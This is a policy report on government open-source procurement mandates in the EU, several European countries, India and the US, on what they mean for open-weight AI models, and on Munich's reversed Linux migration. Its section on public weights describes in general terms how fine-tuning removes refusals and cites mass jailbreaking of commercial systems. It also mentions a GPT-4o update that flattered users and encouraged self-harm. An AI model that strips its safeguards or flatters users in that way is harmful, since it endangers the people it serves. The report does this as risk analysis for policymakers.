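# Government open-source mandates and their consequences for the safety of open-weight AI models

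## Open-source mandates, open-weight models and the question that joins them

An open-source mandate is a rule that favours open-source products when public bodies buy software. Governments wrote most of these rules with operating systems, databases and office programs in mind. Some now want the same preference to cover artificial intelligence (AI), where the nearest equivalent is a model that anyone can download and run. Such a model raises a safety problem that a word processor does not, because its developer has usually trained it to refuse dangerous requests and anyone with a copy can undo that training.

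A German federal ministry that wants an assistant to summarise files and draft letters could subscribe to a commercial chatbot and send its documents to the supplier's computers, or it could run a model on government machines. Under the federal e-government act, reproduced in Lexmea's *§ 16a EGovG*, authorities should give open-source software priority over software with closed code or a restrictive licence. ITZBund, the federal IT service centre, has used open-source components to build KIPITZ, a shared platform for running models on government machines, according to *AI Plattform "KIPITZ"* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. A paper on the transparency site FragDenStaat (2024) shows that officials planned in April 2024 to start the platform on Microsoft's Azure cloud and move it to ITZBund's own hardware in the long run. *Digital sovereignty and large language models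 in federal administration*, a study by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, reports that the language models in federal use are mainly non-European open-source models on the administration's own hardware. Heise's news report *Invisible Revolution* describes KIPITZ itself, the German-written part, as a closed-source development that uses open-source models. Most of these models are open source only in a loose sense.

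### Software, weights and degrees of openness

Programmers write software as source code, text that anyone with a copy can read to see what the program does and edit to change it. The GNU Project, a long-running campaign for free software, lists four freedoms that users should have: to run the program, to study and change its source code, to redistribute exact copies, and to distribute modified versions. "Free" refers to these freedoms, not price. "Open source" covers much the same software, with more emphasis on the technical side than on users' liberties.

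A language model has no source code in quite this sense. Its developer chooses an architecture (the layout of the calculations), runs a vast amount of text through it, and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. The weights determine how the model responds, but nobody can read them as a programmer reads code. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, which means continuing to adjust them on a smaller set of data, such as a ministry's past correspondence, at a small fraction of the original cost.

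The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science for policymakers, has a seven-level scale for how openly developers share their models. At the closed end, developers keep the weights, and outsiders can use the model only through an application or an API, which lets other programs send it requests. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model this way, but the model is still closed because customers don't get the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. A fully open model also comes with its training code and data. Most models called open source are only open-weight, because their developers withhold the code and data. A few, such as Meta's Llama models, also have restrictive licences.

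The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has tried to apply the four freedoms to AI. Its AI definition requires the weights, the complete training code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Most open-weight models do not meet this definition. Other bodies define openness differently. The Dutch research organisation TNO distinguishes five levels of openness in *Open and European language models* (2026). It warns that suppliers largely choose their own labels and sometimes engage in "open washing", advertising the open parts of a model while withholding what a scientist or lawyer would need.

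This ambiguity matters a great deal for a purchasing rule, because the same model can pass one definition and fail another. It matters less for safety, because the weights alone are enough to run the model unobserved and alter it, although training data and code make it easier to scrutinise and rebuild.

### Grades of mandate, motives and two waves of adoption

The weakest mandates are permissions, which confirm that an agency may choose open source. Under a preference, which is stronger, officials should favour open source, typically when offers are otherwise comparable, but they keep their discretion. Under a comply-or-explain rule ("open, unless"), an agency can still buy closed software if it gives a reason, so the rule's force depends on whether anyone reads the reasons and can reject a bad one. A requirement rules out closed software, perhaps with narrow exceptions.

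*Government Open Source Policies*, a survey by Lewis, Hinck and colleagues for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, used a similar scale. It reserved the word "mandate" for outright requirements and had no separate grade for comply-or-explain rules. It also left out decisions simply to buy open-source products, because these may reflect only price or quality. Conversely, a written policy does not prove that a government bought open-source products.

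Governments usually give several reasons at once for open-source policies. Open-source software carries no licence fee, though support and training still cost money. It reduces lock-in, or dependence on a supplier that is costly to leave, because another firm can take over the same code. Officials or outside experts can inspect the code for flaws. It also serves digital sovereignty, a state's ability to run, inspect, change and keep its systems without a foreign supplier's consent. In the largest count of such policies, CSIS's *Government’s Role in Promoting Open Source Software*, the most common stated aim was modernisation, a broad category that includes digitisation and interoperability. Support for national industry appeared in 20 percent of policies, lower costs in 18 percent and transparency in 8 percent. For AI, sovereignty is probably a stronger motive than cost, because a government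 that runs its own model has to pay for expensive hardware.

Governments adopted open-source policies in two waves. In the 2000s, Venezuela, Ecuador and others issued decrees to move their administrations to free software. CSIS found 669 initiatives between 1999 and 2022, with a peak of 58 in 2003; an earlier edition had found 364, according to the Open Source Initiative's *CSIS Updates Open Source Policy Survey*. Mandatory purchasing rules failed more often than any other kind of initiative and became less popular after 2013. That failure rate may be somewhat misleading, since legislatures keep records of rejected bills while ministries rarely publish the plans they drop. The main theme of the second wave, in the 2020s, is digital sovereignty. Germany's federal, state and local governments made sovereignty a joint aim in 2021 and named wider use of open source as a main way to achieve it,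 according to *Stellungnahme Horstmann*, a statement to the federal parliament. The European Commission has since presented a single package for semiconductors, AI, cloud computing and open source, as Aldane reported in *European Commission tables tech sovereignty package for AI, cloud and opensource*. The CSIS counts show no real trough between the waves, with about 28 initiatives in an average year. The reasons for the policies changed more than their number, and governments now buy AI as well. TNO now calls it essential for Dutch digital sovereignty to encourage open-source and European models.

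### What changes when the weights are public

The developer of a closed model can check who its customers are, filter requests and answers, watch for patterns of abuse, suspend accounts, and change or withdraw the model. These defences are all separate from the weights, and publishing the weights disables them or makes them optional.

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once it is released. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate this with two OpenAI models. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of the closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month from a single hosting site. Hosting sites can delete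 a model, which deters casual users, but copies remain on private machines and other sites. A developer that keeps a model closed can still open it later, but one that releases the weights has to judge at that moment how the model will fare against methods of attack that nobody has yet invented.

The developer also cannot see what happens to the copies. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the developer can neither detect abuse nor trace an incident to a source. Users of an open-weight model also receive a fix only if they choose to install it.

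A developer can publish safety filters alongside the weights, but anyone who runs the model can leave them out. Refusals are harder to remove because they are part of the model. The developer creates them by adjusting the weights late in training, and fine-tuning on examples of compliance reverses the adjustment. Casper and colleagues judge that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to increase the effort an attacker needs, which researchers call tamper resistance. Fine-tuning on harmless data also sometimes weakens refusals, so a ministry that adapts a model to its own files could weaken them by accident.

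Two points weaken the contrast with closed models. First, closed models are also far from secure. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) cites a competition that found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 commercial systems, although the developers of those systems could at least respond. Second, Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open-weight models take so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune that the risk is concentrated among well-resourced actors. This seems right for fine-tuning but less so for running the altered model, because one skilled group can publish a copy that others run on rented computers.

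Releasing a model's weights has substantial benefits. Some research on how models work internally requires the weights, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1, a strong Chinese model, with enabling independent safety research on a system near the frontier (the highest general capability available at the time). Outsiders can check a developer's claims, and security teams can use the models for defence. Hospitals and ministries can keep sensitive data on site, and speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt a model to their needs. Release also spreads power. Three providers account for roughly 88 percent of US enterprises' AI use through APIs, according to Kostanyan's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (World Economic Forum, 2026). Kostanyan works for Reflection, a developer of open models, and has an interest in the point, but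 concentration on that scale would worry many governments anyway.

Whether these benefits outweigh the risks depends on what the model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models "not capable enough to be dangerous". Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for the open-weight developer Z.AI, cite this judgement but omit its condition, even though their document is about frontier models, for which the condition is most in doubt. Bengio and colleagues put open-weight models only 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. The benefit a government wants also matters, because independent research by outsiders needs wide access to the weights, while local control only requires the government to have a copy, which a developer could supply without publishing the weights (restricted weight access).

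The legal status of releasing open-weight models is in dispute. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, has urged US lawmakers to preserve access to them (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026). *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban would look like and how it would affect digital sovereignty. One government could favor open-weight models in its purchasing while another forbids its companies to publish them.

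### From a purchasing rule to a harm

Four steps connect a mandate with misuse. The rule changes what agencies buy, the purchases change what developers release, the releases change what misusers can do, and safeguards limit the resulting harm. As rough arithmetic:

extra harm ≈ a × b × c × (1 − s)

Here, a is the change in purchases due to the rule, b the change in releases per unit of purchases, c the harm that each release would add without safeguards, and s the share of that harm that safeguards prevent. Because the terms multiply, a value near zero for a, b or c makes the whole effect small. The value of c could be negative if defenders gain more from a release than attackers do.

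A rule may fail to change what agencies buy. It may cover software but leave out models or online services, and agencies may routinely use its exceptions or ignore it. Computer Weekly's *Europe's sovereignty ambitions stall at the procurement desk* (2026), a report from a summit of the open-source company Nextcloud, treats procurement decisions as the real test of European policy. If a ministry would have run an open-weight model anyway for privacy, its use of the model is not evidence that the rule had any effect.

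Government purchasing may be a weaker incentive to release open-weight models than it first appears, because an agency can download one and pay its developer nothing. Any money it spends may go to whoever supplies the hardware or support. A submission in the Bundestag's lobby register describes this problem for ordinary open-source software, where service firms underbid the original maker, who then receives nothing, and maintenance suffers. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so public demand would have to be large, or come with payment for the release itself, to change a developer's plans. Purchasing would also not lead to more releases if developers would have published the same models for other reasons, or if agencies are content with small, old ones.

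Whether releasing a model helps people misuse AI depends on the marginal risk, which is the harm the release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. A model that matches one already in circulation adds little. A more capable model also adds little if would-be attackers lack something else, such as laboratory skills or the computing power to run it. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of releases, each acceptable compared with the one before, can raise the total risk considerably.

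A model's safeguards limit harm only if they withstand deliberate attempts to remove them, so they fail when removal takes little money and skill. They hold if tampering takes more money and effort than the misuse is worth to the attacker. They also hold if the developer kept dangerous material out of the training data, because removing the refusals then exposes little of use and the attacker has to supply the missing knowledge. Where a model's own safeguards have failed, the remaining defences are outside AI, such as companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA.

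## What the rules require and whether they cover AI models

A mandate can change what agencies buy only if its wording covers the product. Most purchasing rules in force or under negotiation are about software, and they leave it unclear whether model weights count as software. The EU's AI Act and the American AI Action Plan do mention weights, but neither is a purchasing rule.

### The European Union's strategy and two proposals

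On 3 June 2026 the European Commission adopted an Open Source Strategy and proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA). The strategy does not bind national ministries. In its summary of the plan, *The EU Open Source Strategy*, the Commission promises to make public administrations "anchor users" of open source through procurement guidance and tenders friendlier to open source, and to support new open-source building blocks in several fields, including AI. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which had asked for rules that favour interoperability and independence from vendors, welcomed the pledges as a major step.

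The budget is small. *EU Tech Sovereignty* (2026), by the charity Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), compares the €2 billion that the EU hopes to mobilise over seven years with €264 billion of yearly spending, mostly on proprietary products. Averaged over the seven years, the budget is about 0.1 percent of that yearly spending. FSFE treats the €264 billion as public spending. However, *European open source strategy* (2026), a statement by CNLL, the trade body of French open-source companies, gives the same figure for all European spending on proprietary IT, so the public share is probably much smaller.

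The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) is a proposed regulation that would apply directly in every member state. Article 41, its open-source rule, has "open source first" in its title, but it obliges the Union and the member states only to take "the necessary measures to encourage" public bodies to use open standards and open-source components. Public bodies may weigh functionality, security, total cost and "other relevant, duly justified objective criteria". This is a weak preference, weaker than a comply-or-explain rule, because an agency that buys a closed product does not have to record its reasons or show them to anyone.

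According to CNLL, a stronger draft circulated in late May, and the Commission softened it before adoption. Recital 84, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, seems to be left over from a stronger version. It refers to "obligations to conduct an open-source assessment and to make software available for reuse", but the open-source chapter contains neither obligation. Article 42 only specifies where an agency must list software once it has chosen to publish it. In its statement of 3 June, FSFE describes CADA as requiring administrations to make purchased software available for reuse, which fits CNLL's account of the May draft much better than it fits the adopted text.

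It is not clear that Article 41 covers models. CADA borrows its definitions of "software" and "component" from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, under which software is the part of an information system that consists of computer code, and a component is software or hardware meant for integration into such a system. Weights are numbers that code loads and uses, so whether they fit these definitions could be argued either way. CADA also takes its definition of an open-source licence from the Interoperable Europe Act, which assumes there is source code to publish. Article 37, on joint purchasing by the Commission, lists "software and AI systems" as separate items, which suggests that the drafters did not think software included AI systems. However, Article 41 applies when public bodies build their "cloud and AI ecosystem or stack", and a preference that left out the model would miss the most important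 part of an AI stack. On my reading, the article clearly covers the programs that serve a model but only arguably covers the model itself.

Article 32 does mention models by name, but it concerns origin. In tenders for innovative cloud services and AI systems, buyers would have to credit a bidder's contribution to a European ecosystem, including its use of "software, models or other technology developed in the Union". These criteria must not decide the award, and a recital suggests a ceiling of 15 points out of 120. A closed model trained in Paris could earn points for its origin, while an open-weight model trained in Hangzhou or California would not.

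CADA's strictest purchasing rule, Article 30, is also about control by foreign suppliers. It sorts cloud services into four assurance levels. Every public body would have to use a service of at least level 1, and bodies whose work helps to preserve public order would need level 2, 3 or 4. A buyer could depart from this only if no adequate service exists, if a similar tender in the past year drew no suitable bids, or if compliance would cost disproportionately more. The article sets no similar requirement for openness. The Commission's success indicators include the number of open-source solutions that public bodies release, but not the share of open source in what they buy.

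Critics attack the proposal from opposite sides. Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion conclude in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), written for the think tank Open Future, that the act will probably preserve the status quo. They estimate that about 70 percent of public-sector activities would stay at level 1, and they argue that level 2 still leaves room for "sovereign cloud" offers involving the large American providers. They want Article 41 to become a real "open source first" rule. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology firms, calls the act protectionist in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026). It objects to the sovereignty levels, which it believes no international provider could meet. The two criticisms can't both be fully right about level 2. CCIA doesn't object to the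 open-source chapter, which suggests that its members see little commercial threat in Article 41.

CADA is still a proposal. EPRS's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, listed it as legislation in progress on 18 November. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have an equal say, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, an official summary. Either could strengthen Article 41 or delete it. The act would apply one year after it enters into force.

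The Commission proposed a broader reform, the Public Procurement Act, on 9 September 2026. It would replace three directives with a single regulation, as Jones Day's *Commission Proposes EU Public Procurement Act* explains, and would cover everything from furniture to cleaning. Its "comply or explain" mechanism applies to quality, not open source. According to the Commission's press release, reproduced in 1848's *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic Public Procurement rules*, quality would normally have to count for at least 30 percent of an award, and a buyer who departs from this would have to explain how it will secure quality in another way. Buyers would choose the quality criteria themselves, so a ministry could decide whether to give points for openness.

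The charity FSFE objects in *Public Procurement Act* (2026) that the proposal recognises free software only as a way to pursue innovation. It wants the rights to use, study, share and improve software to guide all software purchases, including established products, and notes that a European supplier does not guarantee control. The preferences for European bidders are more concrete. Buyers could restrict participation to EU or covered operators or give them a scoring advantage, according to Loyens & Loeff's *From three Directives to one Regulation*. The EU institutions aim to finish negotiations in the last quarter of 2027, according to a parliamentary tracker page copied by ANCE (2026), the Italian builders' association.

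### National rules in Europe

Italy has one of the strongest statutes. Before acquiring software, Article 68 of its Digital Administration Code requires public administrations to compare custom development, reuse of another administration's software, open source, cloud services, proprietary licences, and combinations of these. They must consider total cost, open formats and interfaces, and the supplier's guarantees on security and service. The rule is comply-or-explain: an administration may buy a proprietary licence only if its written assessment shows that neither reusable public software nor open source would meet its needs. Article 69 also requires administrations to publish software that they own and that was made to their specifications, with exceptions such as public security and defence. Neither article mentions AI models.

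Italy's Constitutional Court also addressed the objection that a preference for open source distorts competition. In a 2010 judgment on a Piedmont regional law, it held that "free software" refers to a legal characteristic of the licence, which any supplier can choose to offer, and not to a particular technology or brand. The same argument would apply to a preference for open-weight models, since a closed developer could also publish its weights. However, that would be a far larger concession for a company whose main asset is the model.

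France's rule is softer. Article 16 of the 2016 Digital Republic Act tells administrations to preserve control over their information systems and to "encourage" the use of free software and open formats when they develop, buy or use those systems. CNLL points out that Article 41 of CADA uses the same verb. Its evidence that the French rule failed includes the hosting of national health data on Microsoft Azure, large education contracts with non-European software publishers, and an abandoned plan to move the École polytechnique to Microsoft 365. CNLL is a trade body with an interest in a stricter law and chose these cases itself, and the last one ended the way it wanted. But the wording is weak, because an agency can encourage open source in general and still buy closed software every time. A stricter French provision, in the Education Code, gives free software priority in the digital services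 of public higher education. CNLL says authorities have never fully applied either provision, and that the government dismantled its own free-software office in early 2024. The Prime Minister's circular of 5 February 2026 instructs the administration but cannot amend the statute.

Section 16a of Germany's federal e-government act, the rule behind the ministry example in the previous section, binds federal authorities but not the states or municipalities. It uses the verb *sollen* ("should"), which in German administrative law means that an authority must follow the rule in ordinary cases but may depart from it in unusual ones. The priority for open-source software applies to newly acquired software. The section does not mention AI models and has no separate procedure for checking whether a case was unusual.

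The best-known Dutch and Swiss rules are mainly about publishing government software rather than choosing what to buy. The Dutch government's "open, unless" policy, set out in a 2020 letter to parliament, mainly covers the release of source code that the government has paid to develop. The Dutch comply-or-explain duty for purchases concerns open standards, such as document formats, which closed products can also support. Switzerland's federal act on electronic government, in force since 2024, is legally stronger. Article 9 requires federal authorities to publish the source code of software they develop or commission, unless third-party rights or security reasons prevent it. They can still subscribe to a closed chatbot under these rules.

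A publication duty could still matter for AI if an agency fine-tunes a model, since someone might argue that the new weights are software developed with public money and belong in the public domain. The agency would have good grounds to refuse to publish them, because a model trained on official correspondence may reproduce parts of it. The statutes predate this question and do not directly address it.

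### India and the United States

India's 2015 policy on open-source software comes closer to comply-or-explain than most European rules do. It covers central government organisations and those states that choose to adopt it, and makes open source the preferred option for e-government systems. Tender documents must require suppliers to consider open source, and a supplier that leaves it out must justify this in its bid. An organisation can make an exception if no open-source product meets its essential needs, if the need is urgent or strategic, or if it lacks the necessary expertise. The policy defines open-source software as software whose source code users can access, modify and redistribute, all without paying royalties. It predates modern language models and does not mention model weights.

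The United States has taken almost the reverse approach. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 names open-weight models and encourages them, partly because they could become global standards and so have geostrategic value. It leaves the decision to release a model to the developer. Its recommendations include better access to computing power for researchers and start-ups, and help for small businesses that want to adopt open models. It does not direct agencies to prefer open models, so a federal buyer can follow that part of the plan in full and still purchase only closed ones.

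American purchasing proposals deal more with the origin of AI systems and with contract terms. The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for the whole federal government, published a draft AI clause in March 2026. The draft would restrict contractors to American AI systems and let the government use them for any lawful purpose. It does not favor open weights, and it would bind contractors only if the agency put it into contracts. Members of Congress also introduced bills in 2026 to promote American open models, but the bills would create duties for agencies only if enacted.

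Bills against Chinese models could affect open weights more directly. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in June 2025, would have a federal council list AI developed by companies in countries such as China. Agencies could not buy or use the listed AI, except for purposes such as research and testing. The ban would apply even if an agency ran a Chinese model on government hardware, which keeps the data away from the model's developer. Because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, the ban would reduce agencies' choice of open models much more than their choice of closed ones.

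### What counts as open-source AI

A purchasing rule that prefers "open source" needs a test for which AI models qualify. One candidate is the Open Source Initiative's AI definition of October 2024, which requires developers to release the training code as well as the weights. They must also describe where the training data came from, how they selected and processed it, and where others can obtain the parts that are available, but they do not have to publish the data itself. This is a compromise between allowing for data that may be impossible to share, such as medical records or copyrighted books, and letting others reproduce the model exactly, which they cannot do without all the data.

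The Model Openness Framework, which researchers working with the Linux Foundation published in 2024, sorts models into three classes. The lowest, "open model", requires the architecture, the final weights and basic documentation. The middle class, "open tooling", adds the code for training, evaluating and running the model. The highest, "open science", adds the training data and a research paper. Each part must carry a suitable open licence. For tenders, a graded scheme seems better than a single pass mark, because a ministry that only wants to run a model locally could require the lowest class, and one that needs to audit the training could require a higher one.

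CADA and the EU strategy use neither. According to CNLL, the strategy relies on the Open Source Initiative's older definition for software and lists accepted licences such as Apache 2.0, MIT and the GPL. CNLL wants the EU to adopt the AI definition for AI systems. Until it does, a supplier could release weights under an Apache licence, publish nothing about the training, and reasonably claim to meet the software definition.

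Many open-weight licences do not meet even the software definition of open source, which forbids discrimination against persons, groups or fields of endeavour. Meta's Llama licences require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for a separate licence, and they prohibit certain uses. For the multimodal Llama 4 models, which handle images as well as text, the licence also withholds rights from individuals living in the EU and companies based there. Other developers have used "responsible AI" licences, which let anyone copy and modify a model but ban specified harmful uses.

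Restrictions on harmful use are one reason that a model fails the open-source test, so a strict mandate would favour models whose licences contain no such restrictions. The loss to safety is probably small in practice, since a licence is unlikely to stop someone planning a serious crime. The restrictions could matter more for companies that host models or build products on them, because these companies have assets and a reputation to protect.

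### Open models under the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates the supply and use of AI and sets no rules for what governments buy. But it contains the clearest legal treatment of open weights. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Article 53 exempts a developer from both duties if the licence allows people to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and if the weights, architecture and usage information are public. The developer must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content.

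This definition does not require the training code or data, so it is easier to meet than the Open Source Initiative's AI definition. Some open-weight licences still fail it, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that limit a model to research or non-commercial use, or that set thresholds on the number of users. The guidelines allow narrow and proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety. A model could therefore count as open source under the AI Act but fail the Open Source Initiative's test because of a safety clause.

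The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The act presumes this when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds. The developer must then provide the full documentation, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft or attack. Charging for the model can also end the exemption, according to the act's recitals. Publishing the weights remains legal in either case.

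Most frontier models exceed the threshold, so the exemption has little value for them. A developer that released such a model in response to public demand would have nearly the same legal duties as a closed competitor, but fewer ways to control it afterwards. Small models for summarising and drafting may stay below the threshold and keep the exemption.

The ministry may also have its own duties. An assistant that drafts letters is usually not a high-risk system, but one that helps decide who receives benefits may be. The rules for high-risk systems apply even under an open licence. An agency that fine-tunes a model can also become the legal provider of a new one. The Commission's guidelines set the indicative threshold for this at one third of the computing power used to train the original model, far more than ordinary fine-tuning on a ministry's files would use.

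### One tender under four rules

Suppose that a ministry wants an assistant that summarises files and drafts letters for 10,000 officials. It receives four bids:

- a closed model that the supplier runs as a cloud service;
- an open-weight model whose licence restricts some users and uses;
- an open-weight model with an Apache licence but no training code or data;
- a fully open model with its weights, code and data under open licences.

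The rules differ slightly in what they cover, so the same bids get different treatment under each. The table assumes that all four bids meet the ministry's technical requirements.

| Rule | Closed model | Weights, restrictive licence | Weights, Apache licence | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADA, Article 41 (proposed) | Allowed | Allowed, no encouragement | Encouraged if weights count as a component | Encouraged, with the same doubt about the weights |
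| Germany, section 16a | Lower priority | Lower priority | Probably priority | Priority |
| Italy, Article 68 | Only if open options are inadequate, with a possible way round for cloud services | Probably the same as proprietary software | Probably counts as open source | Counts as open source |
| India, 2015 policy | Needs a justification | Needs a justification | Uncertain | Preferred |

The closed model fails every openness test, but no rule excludes it outright. Under Article 41, the ministry could choose it for better functionality without breaching any duty. In Germany, the ministry could choose it only in unusual circumstances. In Italy, the ministry would have to show in its written comparison that the open bids were inadequate, which is difficult if they all meet the requirements. But Article 68 lists cloud services separately from proprietary licences, and the explicit restriction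 applies to the licences, so on a literal reading a closed model sold as a cloud service might avoid the restriction.

The second bid's restrictive licence puts it in nearly the same position as the closed one. Section 16a gives open-source software priority over software whose licence restricts use, redistribution or modification, and Llama-style terms restrict use. India's definition requires the right to modify and redistribute the source code, which a developer that publishes only weights does not grant. The ministry would still get most of what it wants from such a model, including the ability to run it locally and fine-tune it.

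The Apache-licensed model is the hardest to classify. Its licence is open source, and the program that runs it is usually public. The model qualifies if "source code" means that program, but not if it means everything a developer needs to rebuild the model, because the training code and data are missing. None of the four rules settles which meaning applies. A purchasing office would probably treat the licence as sufficient, because otherwise it would have to reject many of the most capable downloadable models.

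Of the four models, only the fully open one qualifies with little dispute, and it may also be the weakest. If the ministry sets its accuracy requirement high enough, bids based on open models will fail it before the open-source preference applies. All four rules allow this in some form, through exceptions for functionality, adequacy, essential needs or unusual cases. Estimating how often agencies use these exceptions requires the surveys.

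CADA's origin criterion could also outweigh its preference for openness. Suppose a closed European model scores 80 points on price and quality and a fully open American model scores 90. If the European bid receives all 15 points for its contribution to the European ecosystem and the American bid receives none, the closed model wins by 95 to 90. A European company that hosted the American model on European hardware could recover some of those points. Article 41 would give the open bid no points for openness unless the ministry chose to add a criterion for it.

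## Case reports of government migrations that were reversed

An agency that chooses open source can later reverse that decision, which ends its demand for open-source software. In the best-documented case, Munich took about nine years to move most of its office computers from Microsoft Windows to Linux, a free operating system. The city finished in 2013 and voted in 2017 to return to Windows. Vienna, the German Foreign Office and Freiburg also abandoned migrations, but these cases are less well documented. None of the four acted under a law like Italy's Article 68 or Germany's section 16a. Each migration depended on a decision by a council or ministry, which the same body could reverse.

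### Munich's decision and the design of LiMux

In 2003 Munich had to replace Windows NT 4.0 because Microsoft was about to stop supporting it. A study for the city council compared moving to Windows XP with moving to Linux. Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, interrupted a skiing holiday in March 2003 to make a better offer, and two months later the company cut the price by millions of euros, according to *How Munich rejected Steve Ballmer and kicked Microsoft out of the city*. The council still chose Linux, more for independence from suppliers than for lower costs, and gave the final go-ahead in June 2004. The city paused that summer to examine the legal risk from software patents, and began moving desktops only in late 2006.

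LiMux was the name of both the project and the city's own version of Linux, which city staff built first on Debian and later on Ubuntu, two widely used free systems. Users got the office suite OpenOffice (from 2012 its offshoot LibreOffice), the Firefox browser and the Thunderbird e-mail program. The city also wrote an extension called WollMux to manage letterheads, forms and blocks of standard text, and published it as open source in 2008.

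Specialist programs, such as those for registering residents or collecting business tax, were harder to replace. The plan was to buy or build versions that ran in a web browser and would therefore work on any desktop operating system. Programs that needed Windows stayed on Windows machines or ran on central servers that sent only the picture to the user's screen, so the design included some use of Windows from the start.

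Munich could change its office suite first because OpenOffice also runs on Windows. By May 2009 the city had installed OpenOffice on 12,000 machines but Linux on only 1,800. By late 2012 it had moved 12,600 of 15,500 desktops to LiMux, its version of Linux, and it declared the project complete in 2013. The City of Munich's *Ausplanung des IT-Gutachtens zur Neuorganisation der städtischen Informations- und Telekommunikationstechnik* (2017), the planning paper for the later reversal, lists about 18,500 LiMux machines and 10,700 standard Windows machines. LiMux had passed its original target, but more than a third of the city's computers still ran Windows.

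### The vote to return, and the change of course in 2020

Dieter Reiter became mayor in 2014 and soon spoke openly about returning to Windows. The council ordered an outside review of the city's IT in 2015, and the consultancy Accenture delivered it in 2016. In February 2017 the council asked officials to plan a single Windows desktop for the whole city. The full council approved the plan on 23 November 2017. Silicon UK reported that Reiter's Social Democrats (SPD) and the conservative CSU voted for it, while the Greens, the liberal FDP and the small ecological party ÖDP voted against.

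The return was slow as well. The city expected to have the new Windows desktop ready by the end of 2020 and to finish installing it in late 2022 or early 2023. To keep the old machines secure until then, it had to develop another version of LiMux in 2018. It postponed the decision to replace LibreOffice with Microsoft Office citywide.

In May 2020 Munich's new coalition of Greens and Social Democrats agreed to prefer open standards and free software wherever technically and financially possible, but it did not revive LiMux. In October 2024 the city adopted a five-point open-source plan and set up an office to carry it out, with €200,000 for short-term posts, about 0.4 percent of what it had budgeted for the Windows desktop.

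### The disputed cost figures

Accounts of Munich's migration mostly cite three sets of figures that cover different things: the savings the city claimed, the results of a Hewlett-Packard (HP) study that Microsoft commissioned, and the cost of switching back.

| Estimate | Who produced it | What it counted | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| €23m for LiMux, against €34m for Microsoft products (2012) | The city | The move to Linux and OpenOffice, including outside firms and staff time for management, training and testing | Possibly the continuing staff cost of maintaining LiMux and the extra cost of specialist programs |
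| €60.6m for LiMux, against €17m for Microsoft products (2013) | HP, for Microsoft | Total cost over about ten years, with support for 12,000 Linux machines from 2003 | Any upgrade beyond Windows XP and Office 2003 |
| €49m to return to Windows (2017) | The city | Six years of licences, hardware, training, program changes and installation, plus 6,000 Microsoft Office licences | The full move to Microsoft Office and the value of the discarded LiMux work |
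| €66m to return to Windows | Accenture | Windows 10 and Office 2016 on most workstations by 2020 | New computers, for which the Greens would have added €15m |

The city's own claims varied because they covered different items. Christian Ude, Reiter's predecessor, said in 2012 that the city had saved more than €4 million on licences. That November, the city announced a total saving of over €11 million, according to the trade magazine CIO. Ubuntu, which had an interest in a good result, put the saving at more than €10 million in a customer story, including €6.8 million on Microsoft licences. All of these figures depend on an estimate of what Microsoft's products would have cost, and Munich might have obtained a discount, as it could have in 2003.

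The city found LiMux €11 million cheaper than Microsoft's products, but HP found it €43.6 million more expensive, a difference of almost €55 million. About €17 million of the difference comes from the estimated cost of Microsoft's products. The city priced Windows 7 and a new version of Office, while HP priced Windows XP and Office 2003, which were about ten years old when HP's study appeared. The remaining €38 million or so comes from the estimated cost of LiMux.

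HP's assumption about support probably explains part of that. In a reply that appears in English in Bristol Wireless' *Munich responds to FUD report on LiMux*, the city objected that HP had counted support costs for 12,000 machines from 2003. Munich had moved no desktops by then and only 1,800 by May 2009. The city also rejected HP's count of the remaining Windows machines. Munich had moved 13,000 of 15,000 planned machines by January 2013, according to a translation by the advocacy site Techrights (2013).

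Microsoft and HP declined to publish the study, although an HP employee gave figures to the magazine *Focus*. The H's *City of Munich disagrees with HP's Linux migration study* (2013) gives both totals, but outsiders could not check HP's calculation, and the city had only a short summary. HP's figure deserves little weight for that reason alone. A modest saving is more plausible, though the CSU also had a fair objection to the city's figure. A City of Munich council paper reproduces the party's 2017 motion, which asked for an independent auditor to count the staff who supported and developed LiMux and the extra cost of special programs.

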